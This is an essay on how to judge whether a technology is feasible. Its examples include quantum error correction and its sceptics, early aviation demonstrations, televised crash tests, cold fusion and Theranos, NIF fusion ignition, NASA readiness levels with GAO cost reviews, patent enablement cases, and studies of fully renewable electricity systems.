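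The larger risk is that the trend will stop. To see whether the error rate has a floor, the Google team ran the repetition code, a simpler code that corrects only one of the two types of quantum error but reaches much greater distances on the same hardware. On earlier chips, high-energy particles had caused bursts of errors every ten seconds or so, which stopped the improvement at about one error in a million cycles. A change to the circuits removed most of that problem. The new floor was about one in ten billion, because of bursts that struck roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once, about once an hour, for reasons the researchers did not know. A similar floor in surface codes would still allow an error rate of one in a million, but it would rule out some of the larger computations people want to run.

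### Dyakonov's objection

In *When will we have a quantum computer?* (2019), the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov answers "never". Describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes about 10³⁰⁰ continuous quantities, far more than the number of particles in the universe, and he thinks it unimaginable that anyone could control them all. He adds that the threshold theorem rests on assumptions that no device can satisfy exactly, and that theorists have not said how much precision is enough.

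The large number is less of a problem than it seems, because engineers control the qubits, a few at a time, and not each of the numbers needed to describe them. Describing the chances of every joint outcome of 1,000 ordinary coins also takes about 10³⁰⁰ numbers, and nobody has to control those one by one.

Dyakonov asks whether a device must realise √2, which appears in many quantum operations, as 1.41 or as 1.41421356237. If an operation that should put a qubit into an equal combination of 0 and 1 uses 1.41, the resulting state is wrong with a probability of about nine in a million. That is about a hundredth of the error rate of a good two-qubit operation, so 1.41 is precise enough. Small errors in the same direction could add up over many operations, but the comparisons interrupt this build-up. Each comparison turns a slightly wrong state into either a correct state or a plainly wrong one,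 and the code can repair a plain error.

In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it striking that Dyakonov proposes no general principle that would make large quantum computers impossible. Dyakonov would need such a principle to argue that they can never be built, but not to doubt that engineers will succeed, and he had better evidence for that doubt. In 2002 an American expert panel set a goal of running a simple error-corrected algorithm on about 50 qubits by 2012, and in 2019 Dyakonov could fairly call that expectation "wildly off the mark". He had written in *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014) that "it is for the believer to give a convincing proof". The Google experiment supplies part of that proof, since it showed errors falling at close to the predicted rate in a system of about 100 qubits.

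### Kalai's objection

The mathematician Gil Kalai has made claims that experiments can test more directly. Kalai (2019) argues in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* that noisy devices of up to a few hundred qubits have very little computing power, too little to create good error-correcting codes. He predicted that attempts to build distance-5 surface codes would fail, that the difficulties would be evident even at distance 3, and that qubits could not become much better than the best then available. He acknowledged that the argument is weak where it draws conclusions about small devices from mathematics that describes very large ones. Google's distance-5 and distance-7 codes are strong evidence against his prediction about surface codes.

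The experiment does not settle another of his arguments. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, Kalai (2026) returns to his 2006 conjecture that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, some noise scrambles both at once, about as often as a two-qubit operation scrambles its qubits. Suppose a computer entangles two qubits through a third one between them, and each operation scrambles its two qubits with probability t. Under standard models, the outer pair is scrambled jointly with probability t², because both operations have to fail. Kalai predicts a probability close to t. In his example t is 0.5%, so the predictions are 0.0025% and roughly 0.5%. Three qubits are enough to test this, although it is difficult to separate this kind of noise from other kinds.

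If the conjecture were true of most pairs in a large code, many qubits would sometimes fail together, and a larger code would give little protection. In a simple model that Kalai analyses, with t at 0.5%, at least a quarter of the qubits fail together in about 0.1% of cycles. Google's distance-7 code was too small to rule this out, because its total logical error rate was 0.143%. A distance-13 code that followed the trend would fail in only 0.015% of cycles, which would be hard to reconcile with the model. The much lower floor in the repetition-code test is weaker evidence here, because that code can store a definite 0 or 1 with almost no entanglement.

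Other theorists have tried to weaken the theorem's assumptions. The physicist John Preskill proved that error correction can still work with correlated noise if the correlations fall off fast enough with distance and with the number of qubits involved. Kalai replies that he doubts they fall off that fast. Kalai and the mathematician Greg Kuperberg also proved that error correction can survive noise that spreads from qubit to qubit. Kuperberg considered this a successful answer to Kalai's scepticism, but Kalai did not.

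Kalai says that he devised the conjecture by asking what kind of noise would make error correction fail, and that he did not think it should change anyone's mind. That seems right, because the conjecture identifies an assumption worth testing but gives little reason to think the assumption is false.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Other teams have since reported surface codes below the threshold. A Chinese group did so in 2025 with its own superconducting processor. In October 2026, *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reported that logical errors fell as code distance increased on an IBM processor that outside users can use over the internet. These results make it unlikely that Google's result came from a peculiarity of one chip or laboratory.

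The IBM result comes from selected patches of the processor. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), a study of the same machine, found that its average components should be good enough, but a few poor qubits greatly limited the benefit of a larger code. Larger codes are more likely to include bad qubits. If one qubit in a hundred were bad, 84% of distance-3 patches would contain none, but fewer than one in a million distance-27 patches would. Builders of large codes will therefore have to work around defects. The researchers did this by giving extra work to some of the qubits that make comparisons, and their distance-5 code then had fewer errors than the typical distance-3 code within the same area.

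A computer also has to operate on its logical qubits, whereas the Google experiment only stored one. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes three basic logical operations on a real device. Simulations based on the device's measured errors suggest that larger codes would not yet clearly improve these operations, but would if physical error rates were halved.

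### What only experiments could settle

Calculations showed that a chain reaction in uranium-235 could proceed faster than the metal expanded, and that quantum error correction could work even when the corrections themselves were faulty. They also revealed the weakness of the classical Super, an early hydrogen bomb design, without an expensive test. The remaining uncertainties required experiments of very different sizes.

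Some of the doubts concerned a single number, such as the fission cross-section of uranium-235 or the rate at which reactor plutonium gives off neutrons. Physicists could settle these by measuring small samples, then repeat the calculation with the right value. Implosion was harder because it was unclear how its many known effects would combine, and the designers still needed the Trinity test after many partial experiments. The xenon at Hanford and the hourly error bursts at Google were harder still to foresee, because they appeared only when people ran a machine at higher power, or watched it for longer, than anyone had before.

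Experiments are also needed to determine whether noise stays weakly correlated across thousands of entangled qubits. The threshold theorem assumes that it does, so checking the proof cannot show whether this is true.

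## What prototypes and public demonstrations show

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest covered 852 feet (260 metres) in 59 seconds. Five local people watched, and one of them photographed the first take-off. The flights refuted Newcomb's argument against the aeroplane, yet many people who followed aviation kept doubting the Wrights until 1908.

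### What the Wrights' audiences could check

By October 1905 the Wright brothers could circle a pasture near Dayton, Ohio, for 39 minutes and cover 24 miles. They then stopped flying for two and a half years, because they wanted a buyer to sign a contract before competitors could study the machine. Anyone who asked for proof had to rely on the brothers' word and on witnesses.

It was reasonable to doubt the Wrights. Other inventors had claimed flights they never made. Reporters invited by the Wrights in May 1904 had seen the machine barely leave the ground, and a newspaper account of Kitty Hawk had put the longest flight at three miles, nearly 20 times the real distance. In January 1906 Scientific American questioned the Dayton flights, partly on the grounds that American reporters would surely have uncovered them. Its editors then wrote to witnesses, and by April, two years before the public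 flights, the replies had persuaded them that the Wrights had flown.

Wilbur Wright flew at a racecourse near Le Mans, France, on 8 August 1908. He stayed up for less than two minutes, so the brothers learned little about their machine that they had not known in 1905, but the spectators could see that it flew. A falling weight helped to launch it, but that could not explain how it then banked and circled the course. The brothers had a machine to sell, and a flight above a crowd is far harder to fake than a claim of success. Ernest Archdeacon, a leading French sceptic, soon admitted that he had been wrong.

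### From "it worked here" to "it will work there"

Customers usually want something other than the performance they watch. The US Army wanted an aeroplane that could carry two people for an hour at 40 miles per hour, and Wilbur's short solo flight at Le Mans did not test that. Anyone who reasons from a demonstration to a later use relies on four assumptions:

- The result is real, and not a mismeasurement or one lucky run among many failures.
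- The device did the work, without hidden help.
- The conditions resembled those of use.
- The performance will survive an increase in size, number or speed.

If each of the four assumptions has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%. If one is false, the technology may still work, but the demonstration is much weaker evidence that it will.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had trouble extrapolating from small models to a piloted aircraft. In 1896 he flew unpiloted steam-powered models for more than half a mile. His piloted machine had about three and a half times their wingspan, and it fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew. Langley blamed the catapult, but later engineers have mostly blamed wings that were too weak for a machine of that size.

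In 1914 the Smithsonian paid Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft builder whom the Wrights were suing over their patent, to test Langley's machine again. Curtiss got it off the water for short hops, and the museum labelled it the first aeroplane capable of carrying a man in sustained flight. But Curtiss had changed the wings, bracing and controls, so his hops did not show that Langley's original machine could fly. The Smithsonian listed the changes and withdrew its claim in 1942.

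The philosopher Catherine Kendig finds that researchers usually define "proof of concept" briefly or not at all, and she warns that the phrase could come to cover anything scientifically exciting. Using an example from synthetic biology, she argues that a proof of concept also provides a proof of principle, and that this results from decisions spread across the researchers, their tools and techniques, and other groups working on related problems. Her main interest is ethical, since she thinks an account of responsibility has to extend as widely as those decisions do. Her analysis also matters for feasibility, because if a result depended on one laboratory's tools and skills, another team may fail to repeat it even though the principle is sound.

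In 2000, Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built a genetic clock by putting a ring of three genes into bacteria, with each gene switching off the next. Around 40% of the cells visibly glowed and dimmed, about once every two and a half hours. This was enough to prove that people can design a genetic oscillator, but a dependable clock would have to work in far more of the cells.

*Exploration, iterativity and kludging in synthetic biology* (2011) notes that people often call work in the field a practical "proof" of mathematical models and design strategies, but that much of this work consists of exploring, repeating and kludging, or fixing things by whatever means works. The more kludging a success needed, the less it supports the design method. One circuit that was tuned until it worked is weak evidence that the method will work for a different circuit.

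### A train crash and a plane crash

In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a diesel train at 100 miles per hour into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. Millions watched on television. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, as saying that anyone still unconvinced was "not going to be convinced by anything".

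The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes an experiment, whose outcome the experimenters don't know, from a display of virtuosity, in which experts perform something they have already mastered. He considers the train crash a display. The board's engineers had already dropped flasks and crashed scale models, and they were confident that this flask would survive.

A rehearsed demonstration can still be good evidence for people who did not see the rehearsals. The flask survived with almost no loss of internal pressure, but the board had chosen the flask, the train and the angle. Greenpeace objected that other flasks in use were weaker, and that a flask thrown against a bridge abutment would hit something much harder than the front of a locomotive, which crumples. To judge Marshall's claim that the flasks were safe, the audience needed to know whether this crash was close to the worst realistic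 accident, which they could not see on television.

Later that year the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 in the California desert. Its tanks held anti-misting kerosene, which contains an additive that makes it less likely to break up into a flammable mist. The organisers expected another display, but the left wing struck the ground first, the aircraft swung round, and one of the steel cutters placed on the ground to open the tanks tore into a running engine. A fireball covered the aircraft, and firefighters needed more than an hour to put out the fire.

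Television reports treated the fuel as a failure. Its supporters answered that the first fireball had died down quickly and that the crash had been harsher than planned. By Collins's distinction, the display had become an experiment, and a poor one, because nobody had crashed an identical aircraft carrying ordinary fuel for comparison. The film could show that the additive did not prevent a large fire in this crash, but not how many lives it would save in a typical one.

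Collins and Evans (2002) list the safety of this fuel among the technical questions that reach the public. They argue that deciding such questions by the widest democratic process risks paralysis, while leaving them to experts invites popular opposition. In both of these cases, viewers still needed an expert to tell them what the crash would have looked like if the claim were false, so televising a crash may not avoid the dilemma, even though everyone can watch.

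### Missile tests and wartime accuracy

The United States tested its intercontinental missiles by firing them west from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. In a nuclear war, crews would have fired them north over the Arctic, many at a time and with little warning. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the dispute over whether the tests predicted wartime accuracy. Critics, some of whom preferred bombers, said unfamiliar variations in gravity on the polar route might push every missile off course in the same direction. Guidance engineers replied that satellites had mapped the Earth's gravity and that the instruments work the same whichever way the missile is heading.

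More tests on the route to Kwajalein could not have shown how accurate a missile would be on the polar route. Suppose a missile's shots scatter around their average landing point by 200 metres, and a constant error puts that point 300 metres from the target. The root-mean-square miss is then √(200² + 300²), or about 360 metres. Repeated shots to Kwajalein let engineers measure the scatter precisely and correct any constant error they find there, but they would not reveal a constant error that arises only on the polar route.

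MacKenzie concludes that people have to judge whether a test is similar enough to actual use, and that their judgements often follow their interests. In *Inventing Accuracy*, he asks whether any sphere of technical fact is "genuinely insulated from politics" (quoted in Loukissas, 2006, *Reading Response*). Interests did shape this dispute, since the bomber's supporters had a reason to find fault with missiles. But a satellite's measurements of gravity do not depend on those interests, so people can at least narrow the disagreement by measuring the condition they disagree about.

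Human behaviour is harder to measure in advance. A missile force, for example, includes crews who have never launched under attack. *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection of papers on experiments and new technologies, reports Kroes's argument that scientific control loses its usual meaning when the system being tested includes people and institutions.

Tests of a missile defense system raised a similar problem. The Washington Post (2000) reported that an interceptor hit its target in October 1999 after distinguishing the warhead from a balloon decoy, and that a second missed the following January because its cooling system failed. The components had not yet been shown to work together in real conditions. The Pentagon had scheduled 19 intercept tests. Even 19 hits would have left some doubt about the interceptor's reliability, because one that hits 85% of the time has about a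 5% chance of passing 19 tests in a row. The tests also would not have included an enemy trying to defeat the system.

In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that a result looks more decisively right or wrong to people far from the work. MacKenzie found a more complicated pattern for missiles. The people who built the guidance systems knew their weak points and were fairly uncertain, and so were outsiders hostile to the programme. The most confident people managed or relied on the missiles but had not built them. Investors and officials who watch a demonstration are often in that position.

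### Cold fusion and Theranos

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a table-top cell. They had passed a current through heavy water, which drove deuterium from the water into a palladium electrode. They reported that the cell gave off more heat than the electricity could account for.

Many laboratories tried to repeat this, and most found no extra heat. Supporters replied that the failed attempts had used poor palladium or had not put enough deuterium into it. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. Scientists can tell whether a replication counts only if they know it was done properly, and in a disputed field they may have no agreed way to know that. He found the problem while studying Joseph Weber, who claimed in the 1960s to have detected gravitational waves. Collins explains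 in Physics Today's *Q&A* that nobody knew then whether a good detector should detect anything.

Cold fusion could be tested without relying on heat measurements, because fusion should leave other traces. When deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, about half the reactions release a neutron. One watt of heat would therefore come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill someone who stood beside the cell for a few hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported vastly fewer, and physicists at MIT showed that even the radiation measurements offered as evidence for those did not look like the effect of neutrons. An unknown kind of fusion might produce heat without neutrons, but the claim would then need new physics as well as a good heat measurement. A panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive later that year. A team funded by Google tried again and reported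 in 2019 that it had found no sign of fusion.

Fleischmann and Pons seem to have believed their result, but Theranos, an American company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, misled people about what its machine was doing. Holmes claimed that the machine could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. At some demonstrations, staff put a visitor's blood into the machine, then took it out once the visitor had left the room and tested it in a laboratory. The company also used software that hid error messages during demonstrations. When it began testing patients, it ran most of the tests on other manufacturers' machines.

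The visitors saw blood go in and results come out, but they didn't see which machine had produced the results, which could be correct even if they came from another machine. A laboratory consultant to the pharmacy chain Walgreens asked to inspect Theranos's laboratory and compare its results with a hospital's. Theranos refused, and Walgreens went ahead with the partnership. The comparison would have tested the results' accuracy, and watching the machine continuously would have shown whether it produced them. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

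### Failed demonstrations

A failure is strong evidence against a technology only if a workable version would probably have passed the same test. Langley's crash was poor evidence about flight in general, because the Wrights used a different design. In September 1908, a month after the Le Mans flight, a propeller on Orville's aeroplane split during the army's trials and caught a wire that braced the tail. The aeroplane crashed, and his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, died. The army gave the brothers more time and bought an aeroplane from them in 1909. The crash was important evidence about safety but little evidence against feasibility, because thousands of people had already seen the Wrights fly.

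A failure is harder to interpret when nobody has yet succeeded. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a small capsule of deuterium and tritium, to compress the fuel until it fuses and releases more energy than the lasers delivered. The facility was supposed to achieve this in 2012 but fell far short. According to *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024), a 2013 experiment turned 1.8 megajoules (MJ) of laser energy into 0.014 MJ of fusion energy, and after the result was published, industry experts and government reports concluded that the existing facility could not produce a gain.

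A NIF shot in August 2021 produced 1.3 MJ of fusion energy, but two more that winter produced only 0.7 and 0.43 MJ. *Cloud and Microjet Mix* (2022), a paper by a Los Alamos physicist dated 30 August, still called ignition elusive and proposed that material thrown off the inside of the capsule might be spoiling the fuel. On 5 December 2022, NIF produced 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light. That was 225 times the fusion energy of the 2013 experiment, with 14% more laser energy.

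The final changes before ignition were small. Osolin (2024), in *LLNL’s Breakthrough Ignition Experiment Highlighted in Physical Review Letters*, reports that the capsule was about 7% thicker than in August 2021 and the laser energy about 7.9% higher. Fusion heats the fuel, which makes it fuse faster, so a small improvement near the threshold can multiply the output. The earlier failures were therefore a poor guide to how close a better target might be to igniting.

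### What the ignition shot settled

In 1997 the National Academy of Sciences defined ignition as getting more fusion energy out than the laser energy put in, so the laboratory could not choose a convenient definition after seeing the result. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) explains that the August 2021 shot fell short of that standard and the December 2022 shot met it. Later shots made it very unlikely that the December result was an error or a fluke.

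| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

Target gain counts only the laser energy that reaches the target as input. The researchers themselves cautioned that the facility typically consumes about 100 times that much energy. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), which presents a competing design, puts the energy stored for a shot at 330 MJ. The record shot of April 2025 returned 2.6% of that amount, as heat and radiation, not electricity.

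This low figure is weak evidence against fusion power, because the designers chose the laser to give the best chance of ignition, not to be efficient. Suppose a plant's laser turned 15% of its electricity into light, and the plant turned 40% of the fusion energy back into electricity. The plant would need a target gain of 1/(0.15 × 0.4), or about 17, just to power its own laser. At the record gain of 4.1, it would recover about a quarter of the electricity that the laser used.

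A plant would also have to fire continuously. At ten shots a second, it would use 864,000 targets a day, and each would have to be cheap and nearly perfect. Inertia Enterprises (2026), a company that wants to build such plants, announced an agreement with Livermore to develop laser diodes, a high-gain target and ways to make targets quickly. Its announcement describes the physics as proven, which is true of ignition. The agreement covers the gain, laser and mass-produced targets that a plant needs because nobody has demonstrated them together.

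NIF's results show how much target quality matters. The shots of February and April 2025 used the same target design, but the second produced 72% more energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. Both shots used capsules in which the concentration of tungsten, added to shield the fuel from X-rays, rose and fell gradually instead of abruptly. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, says that this raised the neutron yield to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot with the older design.

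Wear is another obstacle. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that debris had damaged the final optics and that the facility had temporarily cut its maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ. With enough funding, a planned upgrade would raise the maximum to 2.6 MJ in 2032, and Brunton expects it to produce fusion yields above 30 MJ. A yield of 30 MJ from 2.6 MJ of laser energy would be a target gain of about 12, below the 17 that the hypothetical plant needs to run its own laser.

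## The evidence that agencies, patent offices and reviewers require

Organisations that regularly judge whether technologies are feasible have had to settle how much evidence is enough. Their standards differ partly because their mistakes have different consequences. A government funding fusion research, for example, can accept a chance of failure that would be too high for an electricity company ordering a fusion plant.

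Suppose that acting on a feasibility claim brings a net gain of B if the claim is true and a loss of L if it is false. If P is the probability that the claim is true, acting pays on average when P × B is greater than (1 − P) × L, or in other words when

P > L/(L + B)

A hypothetical laboratory study that would lose $1 million if the technology fails and gain $99 million if it works is worth funding if the chance of success is above 1%. A hypothetical development programme that would lose $10 billion or gain $5 billion needs a chance above two-thirds. This calculation leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which is often best when the programme is expensive and the next test is cheap.

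### NASA's nine levels

NASA rates the maturity of a technology on a scale of nine technology readiness levels.

| Level | What the developers have shown | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles | Published research |
| 2 | A practical application, still speculative | Analysis |
| 3 | That the critical function works | Analysis and a laboratory proof of concept |
| 4 | That the basic components work together | Laboratory test |
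| 5 | The same in relevant conditions, such as a vacuum chamber | Realistic test of components |
| 6 | A working model or prototype in relevant conditions | Realistic test of a prototype |
| 7 | A working prototype in the conditions of use, such as space | Test in actual conditions |
| 8 | That the finished system passes its tests | Qualification of the real device |
| 9 | That the finished system does its job | Successful missions |

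A technology completes technology readiness level 1 when the underlying research appears in a peer-reviewed paper, according to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. At level 2 there may still be "no proof or detailed analysis", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Technology Readiness Levels*. Level 3 adds laboratory studies that check the analytical predictions.

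Analysis alone, however good, therefore takes a technology no further than level 2. Drexler's factory would be at level 2, along with ideas that nobody has worked out in any detail, although the 2025 hydrogen experiment might put one of its reactions at level 3. Tsiolkovsky's rocket would also have been at level 2 in 1903. The scale is useful for tracking a project but is a poor guide to how far to trust a calculation.

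The levels also don't measure how much work remains. In 1991 a new US Navy submarine periscope was at level 5, and sea trials over the next two years took it to level 9. The integrated avionics for the army's Comanche helicopter were at level 3 when the programme began and had not passed level 5 ten years later.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) states that the Air Force's research laboratory considered technology readiness level 6 an acceptable risk for launching a weapon programme and level 7 for starting engineering and manufacturing development. Most of the leading companies that GAO visited wanted level 8 before they put a new technology into a product, because starting development also committed them to manufacturing. Spacecraft builders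 usually accepted level 6, the highest level they could reach without going into space.

People who used the scale told GAO that they made exceptions. They might accept a lower level if a project had plenty of time and money, or want a higher one if the whole product depended on the technology. Even a high level did not guarantee acceptance. The team developing a new Jaguar rejected a night-vision system at level 8 because it cost too much, so the system was technically feasible but not practical for that car.

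### Immature technology and cost overruns

For the 1999 report, GAO studied 23 technologies, 19 from five military programmes and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. It asked the managers to rate how ready each technology had been when it entered a product or programme. It then compared the ratings with the cost and schedule overruns of four of the products.

| Product | Readiness of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Schedule growth |
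|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

The contrast is large, but four products is a very small sample, and both failures were military while both successes were commercial. GAO had picked the companies because they were known for developing products quickly. The managers gave their ratings after they knew which technologies had caused trouble. The figures also leave out the time the successful companies spent before product development began. Hughes waited more than ten years for its solar cells to mature, and Ford worked on the Jaguar's voice controls for about as long.

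Comparing parts within the Comanche programme avoids some of these problems, because they all had the same customer and unstable budget. The rotor and engine, which started at level 5, added little to the overruns, while the avionics and the infrared night-vision system, which started at level 3, added more. GAO cautioned that changes in the programme's scope, funding and pace had also raised its costs.

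GAO counted the Marine Corps' amphibious assault vehicle among the successes because its technologies were fairly mature and it was still within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates. Despite that maturity, prototypes later broke down too often in tests, and the Pentagon announced in 2011 that it would cancel the vehicle.

In a later GAO sample of 52 weapon programmes, research and development costs had grown by an average of about 5% in programmes that began with mature technology and about 35% in the others. This is much better evidence of a link, but it doesn't show that waiting for the technology to mature would have saved the difference. Programmes that need immature technology tend to be more ambitious and might have run over budget anyway. Cost growth also depends on how optimistic the first estimate was.

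In 2000 GAO told Congress that the Pentagon should delay the next phase of the Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, until eight critical technologies were mature. It predicted that going ahead sooner would make cost and schedule problems more likely. According to *GAO Recommends Delay in JSF Program*, a summary by the campaign group POGO, GAO expected all eight technologies to be below technology readiness level 7 in March 2001, and six to be below level 6.

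The Pentagon went ahead. Development cost about 60% more than the 2001 estimate, and the first version entered service in 2015, about five years late. Some of the overrun and delay had other causes, such as excess weight in the version that lands vertically. But by early 2024 the manufacturer had built 1,000 of the aircraft. GAO's low ratings were a good warning about the cost and the date, but they would have been poor evidence that the aircraft couldn't be built.

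GAO wanted the Pentagon to require technology readiness level 7 before committing to develop a weapon. In 2006 Congress instead required officials to certify that a programme's technology had worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6, and allowed them to waive the requirement.

### Patents on things nobody has built

An inventor can get a US patent without building anything. The patent statute, quoted in FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Reaffirms Patent Law’s Enablement Requirement*, requires the application to describe the invention clearly enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use it. Alexander Graham Bell received his telephone patent on 7 March 1876, three days before he first sent an intelligible sentence, and the Supreme Court later upheld the patent.

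This low standard makes sense because a patent on a machine that does not work does fairly little harm. Since nobody can make the machine work, the owner's right to stop others from making it has little effect. The patent may impress careless investors, but it does not commit the government to buy the machine or approve it for flight.

Patent examiners can reject an invention that seems unable to work. The legal scholar Sean Seymore (2011) explains that an invention is not legally "useful" if it cannot produce the intended result, and that the test is whether a skilled person would have reason to doubt the inventor's claims. A later appeal decision that relied on *Newman v. Quigg* held that once an examiner has a reasonable basis for doubt, the burden of proof moves to the applicant.

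The Patent Office treats perpetual motion more strictly than other inventions. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), it made perpetual motion a special category around 1900 because officials thought these applications wasted their time and the inventors' fees. IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011) says the office will not examine such a claim until the inventor produces a working prototype.

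### Joseph Newman's energy machine

The inventor Joseph Newman applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". The Patent Office's appeal board rejected the application in 1982. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), the board objected that no motor could have an efficiency above 100%, though it did not doubt that a skilled worker could build the motor from his description. A motor with an efficiency above 100% would run forever without outside power if its owner fed some of the output back into the input.

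Newman had shown the board a working model, but the board's decision did not mention it. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Newman v. Quigg*, when he went to court he also had reports from universities and elsewhere in which the machine seemed to put out more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. A special master, an expert the judge had appointed to review the evidence, sided with Newman. The judge was not persuaded and ordered a government test. Newman challenged the order in *In re Newman* but won only in part.

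The National Bureau of Standards (1986), the government's measurement laboratory, tested Newman's machine between March and June 1986. The machine ran on 116 nine-volt batteries, according to Invention & Technology. More power went in than came out at every setting the bureau tried. Newman disputed the bureau's test method, but he lost in the district court in 1988 and on appeal in 1989.

Bayes' rule explains why the earlier reports should not have been enough. Suppose the chance that a machine can beat conservation of energy starts at a generous one in a million. If the reports are 50 times more likely when the machine works than when it does not, they raise the chance to only about one in 20,000. The same reports would be very persuasive for a motor that was 5% more efficient than its rivals. Wrongly granting a patent on Newman's machine would have done little more harm than granting one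 on an ordinary motor that failed to work. The stricter standard therefore reflects the conflict with established science much more than the harm a mistake would do.

The board should have discussed the demonstration and explained why it was weak. It had even described a better one, in which Newman would replace the batteries with the machine's own output. If the machine really produced surplus energy, this would have shown it without relying on meter readings.

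### Twenty-six antibodies

The breadth of a claim matters too. Amgen and Sanofi both sell antibodies that lower LDL cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen's patents listed 26 antibodies by their amino acid sequences, and nobody disputed that Amgen could make those. But the patents claimed every antibody that attached to a particular part of the protein and blocked the protein.

In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held Amgen's broad claims to a class of antibodies invalid, because a patent on a whole class must enable a skilled person to make and use all of it. Amgen had offered two methods for finding antibodies in the class beyond those it had identified. A scientist could generate many candidates and test them, or replace some of a known antibody's amino acids with similar ones and test the result. The court regarded these methods as little more than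 research assignments.

Bloomberg Law's *Justices Narrow Patent Enablement Scope in Amgen-Sanofi Case* (2023) reports that the court does not require a patent to specify every antibody it covers. A patent may also leave skilled readers a "reasonable" amount of experimentation (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2023), but broader claims require the inventor to enable more.

Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Affirms Federal Circuit’s Amgen Decision* (2023) notes that the court relied on much older cases. In one, Samuel Morse had invented a telegraph but tried to claim every use of electromagnetism for printing at a distance. In another, two of Thomas Edison's rivals had made a lamp filament from carbonised paper but claimed all fibrous and textile materials. Edison's laboratory tried thousands of plant materials and found very few that worked well.

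The reasoning resembles Smalley's argument about the "short list" of usable reactions. A few successes show that the class has members, but they may be of little help in finding the others. A wrong decision could also have barred Amgen's competitors from selling antibodies they had discovered themselves.

### Can a country run on renewable electricity alone?

Courts and agencies can impose a standard, but scientific reviewers have to persuade other scientists to accept theirs. Heard, Brook and colleagues (2017), in *Burden of proof*, reviewed 24 studies that described electricity systems running entirely or almost entirely on renewable sources. They defined feasible as technically possible with current or near-current technology, and scored each study out of seven on four criteria:

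- Its forecast of energy demand is realistic.
- It simulates supply and demand over short intervals, ideally five minutes, and includes extreme weather.
- It works out which power lines the system needs.
- It explains how the system would keep voltage and frequency stable, which today's large generators do partly through their spinning mass.

In 2017, Heard and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of fully renewable electricity systems and scored their evidence of feasibility out of seven. No study scored above four. Eight did not simulate the system, and twelve assumed unrealistically low demand. The reviewers wanted a detailed model of the whole system and preferably a real system that had already worked. They concluded that there was "no empirical or historical evidence" that such systems are feasible.

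Brown, Bischof-Niemz and colleagues (2018) answered in *Response to ‘Burden of proof’* that many of these criteria measured viability, which includes cost and public acceptance, rather than feasibility as Heard and colleagues had defined it. If a model includes more power lines because they are the cheapest option, that does not make them necessary. For each technical problem, Brown and colleagues looked for existing equipment that would solve it and then estimated the cost.

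To cover a long spell without wind or sun, for example, they imagined Germany keeping enough gas turbines to meet its entire peak demand of 80 gigawatts. This would cost €5.1 billion a year, or 7.3% of what Germans spent on electricity. To stabilise the British grid, they proposed synchronous compensators, which are spinning machines like generators without an engine, at €129 million a year. As in Drexler's method, they chose a crude design because it was easy to analyse and better designs could only cost less, not because they recommended building all those turbines. To keep the system fully renewable, however, the turbines would have to burn synthetic gas made with renewable power, which adds to the cost.

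Brown and colleagues were also right about some of the details. An Irish study found that simulating five-minute intervals instead of hourly ones changed the estimated cost by only 1%. Low forecasts of primary energy use can be realistic, because that measure includes the heat that power stations and petrol engines waste. They calculated that switching the European Union to wind and solar power, heat pumps and electric vehicles would cut primary energy use by 49% without reducing the services people get from it.

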